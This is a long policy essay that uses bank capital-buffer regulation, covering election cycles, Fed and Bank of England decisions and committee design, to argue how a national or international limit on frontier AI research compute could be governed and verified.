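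The largest study of this question, Karsten Müller's *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (2019), covers 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. Müller focused on extra capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, mainly mortgages and consumer loans, and tracked them with an index that rises when a country tightens the requirements and falls when it loosens them.

The index rose by 0.011 in an average quarter. In the quarter before an election, the change was 0.029 lower, after allowing for the state of the economy and the banks. That difference is only about a sixth of the index's standard deviation, but it was enough to turn slow tightening into slight loosening. The effect was 0.053 before close elections and almost zero before elections with a clear winner. It was also more than twice as large during credit booms, when these requirements are most useful.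 Regulators didn't clearly make up the difference after the election.

Müller attributes this more to voters than to banks, because the effect was no larger where banks had more political influence. He cites evidence that American voters punish a president's party for a credit shortage but don't reward it for a mortgage boom. Politicians have sometimes intervened openly. Eight weeks before the 2017 election, for example, Germany's parliament blocked limits on household borrowing relative to income.

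But the result depends on very few events. Countries tightened these requirements 51 times in the sample, and never in the quarter before an election. If elections made no difference, we would expect about three of the 51 to fall in such a quarter, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in thirty. Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original results in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, but the effect vanished when they added newer data. Regulators may have become better at resisting pressure after 2014, or the original pattern may have been partly chance.

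Müller also found much weaker evidence that elections affect general capital requirements, which are more like the countercyclical buffer than mortgage rules are. His study therefore gives some reason to suspect that elections delay tightening, especially when a rule directly affects voters, but it doesn't show that elections usually have this effect.

### The American buffer that never rose

The Federal Reserve (2016) voted in October 2016 to keep the American countercyclical buffer at zero, a few weeks after it had finished its framework for using the buffer. It voted the same way in November 2017 and again in March 2019, when Governor Lael Brainard was the only member to disagree. In December 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that a fourth vote had the same result. The Fed had said it expected to consider the rate at least once a year. *Activating the CCyB*, a post on bankregblog,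 notes that the Fed didn't keep to this and announced no decision in 2021 or the first half of 2022.

The Fed had a reasonable case for keeping the countercyclical capital buffer at zero. Quarles (2019), then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, set it out in *Frameworks for the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*. American banks already had to hold enough capital for bad times, partly because of annual stress tests, in which the Fed estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In the 2018 tests, the largest banks would have come through a severe global recession with more capital than they had before the 2008 crisis. Business debt and asset prices were high, but household debt had fallen relative to GDP, and Quarles judged the overall risk to be normal.

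The American Bankers Association also opposed an increase because of the stress tests, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2019). Critics replied that the Fed had designed the buffer to add to the stress-test requirements. American Banker's *Fed Gov. Quarles is wrong about bank capital buffers* called Quarles's account "revisionist history" and pointed out that Congress had told the Fed to raise capital requirements in expansions and lower them in downturns.

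The Fed's own framework also created a problem. The Fed would raise the buffer only when risks were "meaningfully above normal", so investors would take any increase as a sign that it was worried. In *At the Fed, increasing talk of activating countercyclical capital buffer* (Rocha), the analyst Karen Petrou warned that this could alarm the markets. Regulators with a positive neutral rate can raise the buffer in normal times without sending that signal.

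Quarles acknowledged the main disadvantage of keeping the buffer at zero, which is that the Fed would usually have nothing to release if conditions suddenly worsened. In September 2019 he saw "real merit" in exploring a 1% buffer for normal times, as regreport.info's *Quarles sees real merit in switching on 1% capital buffer* (2019) reports. The American buffer was still at zero when the pandemic began a few months later.

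In Barr's view, officials have since made the stress tests less demanding too. When the Fed proposed publishing its models and scenarios, Barr (2025) objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would use them to game the tests. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted changes to the tests on 29 September by six votes to one, with Barr against. The majority said the changes would make the tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Barr calculates that recent proposals, including changes to other rules, would reduce the capital required of the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion.

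Barr has opposed most of these changes, so he is not a neutral source. Still, the Fed had justified a zero buffer by pointing to other safeguards, and it turned out that those could also be revised during a boom. A government could make the same argument about AI, relying on companies' safety tests instead of a throttle, and then let the tests become easier.

### The increase that Britain cancelled

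Britain's first increase in the buffer, from zero to 0.5%, never took effect. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee announced it in March 2016 and cancelled it on 1 July, eight days after the country voted to leave the European Union. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2016) estimated that this reduced banks' required buffers by £5.7 billion and let them lend up to £150 billion more.

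The committee's explanation for abandoning its first attempt at tightening is more convincing than the sceptical view that it gave up as soon as it met trouble. According to Financial Reporter's *BoE boosts lending by £150bn with capital requirement cut*, the pound fell by 9% between the referendum and 1 July, and the committee saw signs that some of the risks it had worried about were starting to materialise. Regulators are supposed to release the buffer in such conditions.

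The committee cancelled the increase at a single meeting and then took more than two years to reach 1%. This is also a warning for AI regulators, because a committee that could loosen an AI limit in one meeting would face great pressure to do so whenever share prices fell.

### Who decides, and does independence help?

Depending on the country, the power to set the buffer belongs to the central bank, a separate bank regulator, the finance ministry or a committee of several such bodies. In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) counted 12 such committees before the 2008 crisis and 47 in 2017, in a sample of 58 countries.

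Only 13 of the 47 committees were classed as strong, meaning they had a basis in law, a designated chair, a voting procedure, and the power to act themselves or to make other agencies comply with a recommendation or explain why not. By May 2019, 14 countries had used the buffer. After allowing for economic conditions, countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to have used it as countries with the weakest, and they responded more to credit growth.

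Countries whose committees had four or more member agencies were also less likely to use the buffer than countries where a single agency was responsible for this kind of policy. Large committees probably find it harder to agree, and each agency can expect another to take the blame.

In a surprising result about independence, Edge and Liang found that the probability of using the buffer was around 45–50% when a committee or finance ministry could set it directly, or when a committee had a formal advisory role. The probability was about a third of that when an existing bank regulator set the buffer, whether or not the regulator was part of the central bank. They suggest that bank regulators are used to thinking about individual banks, whereas a new body has to build its own process for judging the whole system.

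Müller's results are similar. Central bank independence protected interest-rate policy from elections, but he found little sign that it protected the rules on mortgages and consumer loans. Governments can interfere with these rules more easily, for example by subsidising house purchases, and "financial stability" is too vague a goal for outsiders to tell when a regulator has failed. He also found that elections had a stronger effect on the rules where the central bank's governor had once worked in the finance ministry, and weaker evidence that politically independent supervisors avoided this effect. Legal independence may not be enough if the people involved have close political ties.

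The most important limit of these findings is that Edge and Liang measured whether countries used the buffer, not whether they were right to use it. A determination to prevent another crisis may also have led countries both to create strong committees and to use the buffer, although Edge and Liang tried to allow for this by including the severity of each country's last crisis in their analysis. They also cite an earlier study, by Lim and colleagues (2013), in which regulators responded faster to credit growth where the central bank had a larger role.

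For AI, the evidence supports giving one small committee clear responsibility for setting the limit, but it doesn't support keeping elected politicians out entirely. Voters have a legitimate interest in how much progress to give up for safety. Legislators could settle that question in advance by fixing the range of possible limits, then let the committee choose within it.

Most countries would have to create such a body. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive companies' reports, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could handle technical evaluation. He notes that neither currently has the power to require incident reports, and that the government redirected the Center towards standards and innovation in 2025. An agency responsible for promoting AI would be a poor choice to set limits on it.

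### Making inaction harder

A fixed calendar forces officials to decide even when they would prefer to wait. The Bank of England's *Record of Financial Policy Committee Meeting held on 20 September 2016* (2016), for example, gave the date of the next meeting and the date the committee would publish its record. The Fed had said only that it expected to vote every year, and 21 months passed between its votes in 2019 and 2020. An AI law should therefore state how often the committee that sets the limit must vote.

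Published reasons let outsiders judge a decision, and they are more useful if they include each member's vote. Anyone can read that Brainard voted against a zero buffer and why Barr opposed the changes to the stress tests. If the AI committee's own experts disagreed with a decision to loosen the limit, legislators would want to know. But Barr's warning about gaming also applies to AI, because companies could train their models on published test questions. The committee should publish its reasons and the evaluators' results but keep the questions secret.

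A duty to comply or explain is useful when one body has the expertise and another has the legal power. When the British committee cancelled its increase in 2016, it also recommended that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, reduce some overlapping requirements. *PRA statement on adjustments to firms’ PRA buffers* (2016) set out the PRA's response on the day the committee's report appeared. The weakness of this duty is that any explanation satisfies it. Under a stricter version for AI, the experts' recommendation would take effect after a deadline unless the regulator had published its reasons for rejecting it.

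The default setting may matter more than any of these, because it applies when nobody can agree. To raise its buffer above zero, the Fed would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments for at least 30 days and adopt a final rule. Banks would then usually have another year to comply. If the Fed does nothing, the rate stays at zero. Legislators could reverse this for AI by writing a moderate limit into the law and requiring a vote to loosen it. The limit would then stay in place if the committee deadlocked or had too many empty seats to hold a vote.

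Legislators also need to check the committee's work. The Bank of England must by law present its financial stability reports to Parliament. In the United States, Congress asked for countercyclical capital requirements but the buffer never rose, which suggests that a general instruction isn't enough. Rules that agencies write for themselves are easy to reverse. Mehta cites the process for deciding which American financial firms need stricter supervision because their failure could endanger the system. Officials tightened that process in 2023 and in 2026 proposed undoing part of the change.

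Nobody has measured how much each safeguard contributes. Edge and Liang's definition of a strong committee includes legal status, voting and powers, but not regular meetings or published reasons. The case for the last two rests on common sense and a few examples.

### Pressure on an AI regulator

An AI regulator would face more concentrated opposition than most bank regulators do. Investors have already paid for years of further progress. According to Karpf, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds this year. If a tighter limit reduced expected profits, share prices would fall within minutes, and ordinary people's pensions would lose value.

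Voters may support limits on AI more than limits on mortgages. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But Gallup didn't mention any harm to the respondent, such as a smaller pension or a delayed medicine, so people who support a slowdown in general could still oppose a particular tightening of the limit.

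Politicians' positions can also change too quickly for a regulator to follow. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 President Trump used that word for fears of AI destroying humanity. Fifteen days later he signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). By early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements don't strictly conflict, because someone can want guardrails and still oppose heavy regulation. But a regulator who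 needed the president's approval for each decision couldn't have planned even one quarter ahead.

The Accord has produced some deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A throttle would need auditors and controls like these, so the Accord could help prepare for one. However, none of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive.

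The committee could also face pressure to tighten the limit. After a serious accident, politicians might demand an immediate shutdown, as Leicht expects them to do if no workable limit is ready. The committee could respond without improvising if the law already gave it a strict emergency setting.

### Should the companies set their own pace?

The people with the most influence over pacing proposals also run the companies that a limit would bind. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing he wants the law to require of everyone. Karpf also thinks Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they became inconvenient.

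A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still be a good idea. Karpf's more important argument is about enforcement. He expects that AI evaluators, if they lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have, will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earned, many would eventually apply to join the company, and would have a reason not to offend it in the meantime. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company's success.

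A compulsory levy on the industry could fund competitive salaries for evaluators without giving any company control of the money. Employing 500 experts at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, about a quarter of 1% of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. The law could also prohibit evaluators from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined. A long wait would discourage some good candidates, so the job would have to offer a well-paid career.

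Even well-paid officials can gradually adopt the industry's view if they hear mostly from the industry. Mehta would keep the specialists who respond to dangerous findings independent of the companies. Company engineers could join them temporarily but would step aside when their own employer was involved. The committee that sets the limit could similarly hear from company engineers as witnesses without giving them a vote.

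### When the state abuses the limit

A regulator strong enough to resist the companies could also harm them unfairly. Officials might tighten the rules for a company that had criticised the government and relax them for one that had supported it. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in the summer of 2026 show how much power officials already have over a single company. The officials may have had good reasons, but outsiders could not easily check them.

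The limit could also become a tool of surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan would give governments physical access to almost everything people ask AI to do. The plan includes a promise not to store some customers' conversations but, according to the critique, no mechanism to make governments keep it. A commenter adds that the governments running such a scheme would always prefer it without the privacy protections.

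One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work if AI use were far more private, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. The privacy protections could therefore be stronger, but the author didn't explain who would enforce them. A national throttle raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because under Dean and Larsen's system for tracking compute, companies' logs would contain many customers' full conversations. A regulator needs to know how much compute each activity used, and auditors need to check samples. But officials don't need their own copies of the conversations, so the law should forbid them to have any.

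### Rules or judgement?

A compute cap leaves little room for favouritism, because anyone with the audited figures can check that every company has the same percentage.

The same percentage limit doesn't affect all companies equally. At a 15% limit, a company with 400,000 chips could use 60,000 for research, while a rival with 100,000 could use 15,000. The larger company keeps its fourfold advantage, and the smaller one can no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. A numerical rule also doesn't account for how dangerous a company's work is. Quarles made the point more generally about interest-rate rules when he said that strict rules are as much about ignoring some data as about paying attention to other data.

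Case-by-case judgement, as in a safety gate, can take account of the danger, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether an order against one company was fair.

Edge and Liang's study suggests that a precise rule makes it less important who is in charge. Stronger committees made a large difference to the use of the countercyclical buffer, which depends on judgement, but no difference to the size of the capital surcharges on the most important banks. For the largest international banks, the surcharge follows a fixed formula with 11 indicators. Still, the authority behind a precise rule can loosen it. Barr reports that the Fed has recently reduced the surcharge for the largest American banks.

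An AI law could set the limit for everyone in numbers and leave exceptional dangers to officials' judgement. Officials could impose a stricter limit on one company after a specific finding, such as a failed safety test or a stolen model, but they couldn't give any company a looser one. They would have to publish the reason, leaving out details that would help attackers, and a court would review the order quickly. Because officials couldn't loosen the limit for individual companies, companies would gain less by courting them, although a hostile government could still invent a reason to punish one.

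### A committee that can act, and a limit that stays

The table below combines these safeguards with the illustrative range of 15% to 60% of compute for capabilities research. The numbers of votes and days are suggestions. The last column matters most, because officials under pressure often avoid deciding at all.

| Decision | Who makes it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The range of settings, the default and the definitions | The legislature, by law | The existing law continues |
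| Tightening within the range | The committee, by simple majority every quarter | The current limit stays in force |
| Loosening within the range | The committee, by two thirds, after two good readings in a row | The current limit stays in force |
| Emergency tightening | Automatic when a defined event occurs | It expires after 60 days unless the committee publishes reasons to keep it |
| A stricter order for one company | The regulator, with published reasons and court review | It expires after 60 days |

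The committee might have five or seven members, drawn from no more than three agencies and from outside government. Their terms would be staggered so that no president could replace them all at once. The committee would publish each vote and the setting implied by the indicator within two weeks, and the legislature would question its chair in public at least once a year.

If loosening the limit takes more votes than tightening it, a minority could keep a strict limit in place after the danger has passed, which would delay useful research and make the system harder to defend politically. Legislators could reduce that risk by having the limit return to its default after, say, a year, unless a majority of the committee votes to keep it tighter.

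Even with the committee and the voting rules in place, a future legislature could repeal the limit, and a president could appoint committee members who didn't believe in it or leave the regulator without enough staff. Britain's committee has operated for over a decade with broad political support, but an AI committee would have to win similar support while delaying products that companies and customers wanted.

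The members might also set the wrong limit. They would be deciding how much progress to delay using new indicators, with no past catastrophes to learn from, and often nobody would ever find out whether they had chosen well.

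## Can one country throttle alone?

The United States could probably slow frontier AI on its own for about a year, or for several years if the limit were mild. Most other countries couldn't, because the frontier companies are outside their jurisdiction. Bank regulators faced a similar problem when foreign banks lent across their borders, and they solved part of it by agreeing to enforce each other's capital buffers.

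### How a national requirement leaks

A foreign bank can lend in Britain through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate British company, so British capital rules apply to it. A branch is legally part of the foreign parent and follows the capital rules of the parent's home country.

In their 2014 paper *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, the economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek used this difference to measure how much lending escapes a national rule. From 1998 to 2007, the British regulator gave each bank it supervised its own capital requirement and changed it from time to time. Banks whose requirements rose cut their lending. Competing foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of the cut. The true leak may have been larger, since companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds.

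### Reciprocity between bank regulators

The countercyclical buffer closes most of this gap through reciprocity. The borrower's country sets the rate, and the lender's home regulator has to enforce it.

Suppose country A has a buffer of 2% and country B has none. A bank from B has £40 billion of risk-weighted loans to borrowers in A. B's regulator must make the bank hold capital worth 2% of those loans, or £800 million. A bank from A needs the same amount for the same loans, so neither can undercut the other. B's regulator has to match A's buffer only up to 2.5%. If A raised its buffer to 3%, B's regulator would have to require £1 billion and could decide whether to require the other £200 million. The arrangement doesn't cover investment funds or other lenders that aren't banks.

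No world regulator enforces the Basel Committee's standards, which have no legal force of their own. The Committee can only review how members have applied them and publish grades. In 2014 it graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but it could not fine anyone or make the EU change them. The last parts of the Basel III reforms were due in January 2023, and the United States, Britain and the EU all missed the deadline.

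The system survives such lapses because countries have selfish reasons to take part. A regulator that enforces a neighbour's buffer also protects its own banks from the neighbour's bust, and a country can refuse to license branches of badly supervised foreign banks. A late or weakened rule in one country also does only limited harm to the others. If a country broke an AI agreement, however, a single dangerous model might do great harm, so governments would want much better enforcement than bank regulators have.

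### What could take the place of a borrower's address

Reciprocity works because a loan is tied to the borrower's country. The lender needs that country's permission to do business there, and needs its courts if the borrower doesn't pay. But an AI company can train a model in one country and sell it in many others, and the model can do harm in places where nobody bought it. A government that wants to influence foreign developers has to control something else they need.

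A country could influence foreign developers by restricting access to its customers. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, and an American law could bar any company that exceeded the research cap from selling in the United States, wherever it did the research. This would matter to a company with many American customers, but would have little effect on a military programme or on a developer that gives away an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

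Chips and cloud services give a government more control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese customers were ordering few of them while the country built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, export controls will slow China for some years but lose force as its chipmakers improve.

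Export controls also differ from reciprocity in their purpose. A reciprocal buffer treats foreign and domestic banks alike, while the controls are meant to keep China behind, so Beijing has no reason to regard them as a shared limit. Washington could change that by offering more chips to companies that accepted the American cap and let inspectors verify their compliance. But any company that then cheated would have more computing power with which to exceed the cap.

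### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead over China mostly fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated a lead of four to eight months.

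The gap may have narrowed this year. Since January, the best open-weight models have been an average of only four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But progress is uneven across skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that a Chinese model released in July was significantly worse at hacking tasks than the newest frontier models.

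The two countries can look almost level on test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between their top models. This is consistent with the other figures, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

Even the estimates in months depend on the method, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models every few months, and two models rarely score exactly the same. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 the previous December and 153 in February. China is then seven months behind if measured against the December model, but five months behind if measured against the February one. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

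All these tests also exclude models that companies haven't released. Now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, the measured gap could shrink even if the actual gap stays the same.

### What a lead can buy

If the United States stopped completely, Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the US lead. They reason that much of China's progress comes from using algorithms discovered in America and from distillation (training a model on the output of a better one), so Chinese companies would slow down too if they had nothing new to copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a shorter estimate of around six months.

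A simple calculation shows how much depends on copying. Let L be the American lead in months, s the speed of American progress under the limit, and c the speed of Chinese progress, both as fractions of full speed. The lead runs out after:

L ÷ (c − s) months

Without copying, China continues at full speed and c is 1. If half of China's speed depends on American progress, c is 0.5 + 0.5s. The table assumes a six-month lead and includes two partial limits, the 37.5% and 15% research shares from the illustrative rule. Under these limits, research runs at 81% and 54%, respectively, of the speed it would have with a 60% share.

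| American limit | Months until China catches up, without copying | Months until China catches up, if half its speed depends on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 | 12 |
| 15% of compute for research | 13 | 26 |
| 37.5% of compute for research | 32 | 63 |

The first row reproduces both published estimates, so the estimates may differ mainly in their assumptions about copying. The other rows suggest that a moderate American limit could last for years without China's cooperation. They assume that both countries' speeds stay constant, but China's speed would change if AI began to do most of the research there.

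Nobody knows how much of foreign models' ability comes from copying American ones. mtslive's *America First* takes the argument furthest, suggesting that slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty, but calls this speculation. The post also notes that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American companies now use. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models, which would show a regulator whether limiting releases was enough or whether research inside the companies had to slow as well.

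Theft could end the lead much sooner. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a race to superhuman AI might give China the same capabilities almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues argue that if companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it mattered.

### Would restraint hand over the lead?

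The American government sees its lead as protection. Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. The argument is stronger if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in capability.

Lifland and colleagues reply that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. They would tighten the limit if China regulated similarly and relax it if China accelerated. This is a sensible use for an adjustable limit, but officials would have less time to react than the full length of the lead. Even a well-prepared regulator might take about three months to recognise a change and act on it, and estimates of the lead can be wrong by several months. With a six-month lead, officials would have to start relaxing the limit almost as soon as the lead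 began to shrink.

The rule would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. And it would remove the limit when two rivals were level and racing, which may be when a limit is most needed.

China might restrain its own companies in any case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy institute, describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive in the world. They require models to be registered and tested, and Carnegie judges that they haven't dramatically slowed innovation. That record weakens the claim that only America would accept rules, but China's willingness to test models doesn't show that it would delay them.

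A longer slowdown would therefore need an agreement. Two groups have drafted detailed ones, and both include limits that the parties can change.

### Plan A and its rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the more flexible of the two. *AI 2040* describes it through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They publish AI research and agree on a ceiling for the capability of new models, which they raise at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and other countries join in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

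Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote a little of the plan, explains how the two governments would enforce it. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories can make them. They would then use power consumption and sales records to find the existing chips, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take an estimated one to two years to prepare.

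The AI Futures Project expects this search to find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of 4 million chips, the missing 1.5% would still be 60,000, as many as the company in earlier examples used for research before its limit. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

This is one reason the ceiling rises. Another is that deals collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last of the START treaties on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and then no inspector could watch everyone. The governments would therefore let AI advance to about the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then hold it there while models at that level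 worked on safety.

### A limit of 10²⁴ operations

Scher and colleagues would stop the advance much earlier. Their agreement divides training runs by the total number of operations they use:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train new ones on that scale, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

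The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries with power over AI development. The parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that few governments have to consent. A technical body under the council would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

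The council would probably need to lower the thresholds over time. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues propose to try to prevent this by also banning research into such methods, using interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, so it would be the weakest part of the agreement.

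They admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. The agreement would have to cover more than two countries, because they expect the next-closest country to catch up in a couple of years without worldwide enforcement. Members would respond to outsiders with export controls and sanctions, and would disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

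### Inspecting a rival's data centres

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how ready verification is. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make it very hard to hide an unapproved training run by combining digital records with visits and interviews. Lifland and colleagues are more cautious, because a government can tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't. They want dedicated hardware, such as taps on data centre networks. If a crisis came before anyone had built it, they think each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while.

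The optimistic case is convincing for data centres that inspectors know about. Chips outside the agreement, or "dark compute", are a harder problem, and how much they matter depends on how long a secret project would take. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret project, one that needs ten years has an 11% chance of staying hidden to the end, and one that needs three years has a 51% chance. Anything that speeds up secret research, including the published algorithms that Plan A relies on for openness, therefore makes inspections less effective.

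In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader objected that China might gain even if its project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America. But the agreement would also slow China's lawful companies. The objection holds only if Beijing thinks it is losing the race, which is also why Astral Codex Ten expects it to sign the agreement.

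### Who keeps the lead under an agreement?

Even perfect inspections wouldn't settle what each country gets from an agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably reject the plan for the same reason. Beijing would see an agreement that kept America far ahead as containment. This is the strongest objection to both designs, since neither offers the United States much that it values except lower risk, and an American government that considers the risk small has little reason to sign.

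Governments could try something closer to banking's reciprocity, in which each country sets its own limit and the others match it up to a maximum. Suppose two countries allowed 45% of compute for research and promised to match each other down to 30%. If one tightened to 35%, the other would have to follow. If it tightened to 15%, the other would have to go only to 30%. The countries would not need a joint council, and each could tighten without fear of falling far behind.

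This would require more than bank reciprocity does. A bank regulator enforces another country's rate only on loans made in that country, while an AI regulator would have to slow research at home because another government had decided to. Equal percentages would also tend to preserve America's advantage in compute, which China might refuse to accept.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

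The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have announced nothing about the pace of its development. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the two leaders met in Washington that month, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to use the meeting to create time for AI control to catch up. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

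The result was closer to Campbell's forecast. The leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to the trade site ChinaTechNews (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

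Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump again warned against regulation. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but that promise doesn't restrict how capable the systems become.

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could still help a later agreement, because two governments can't share a limit on capability until they measure capability the same way. They would also need to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and neither has publicly offered to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
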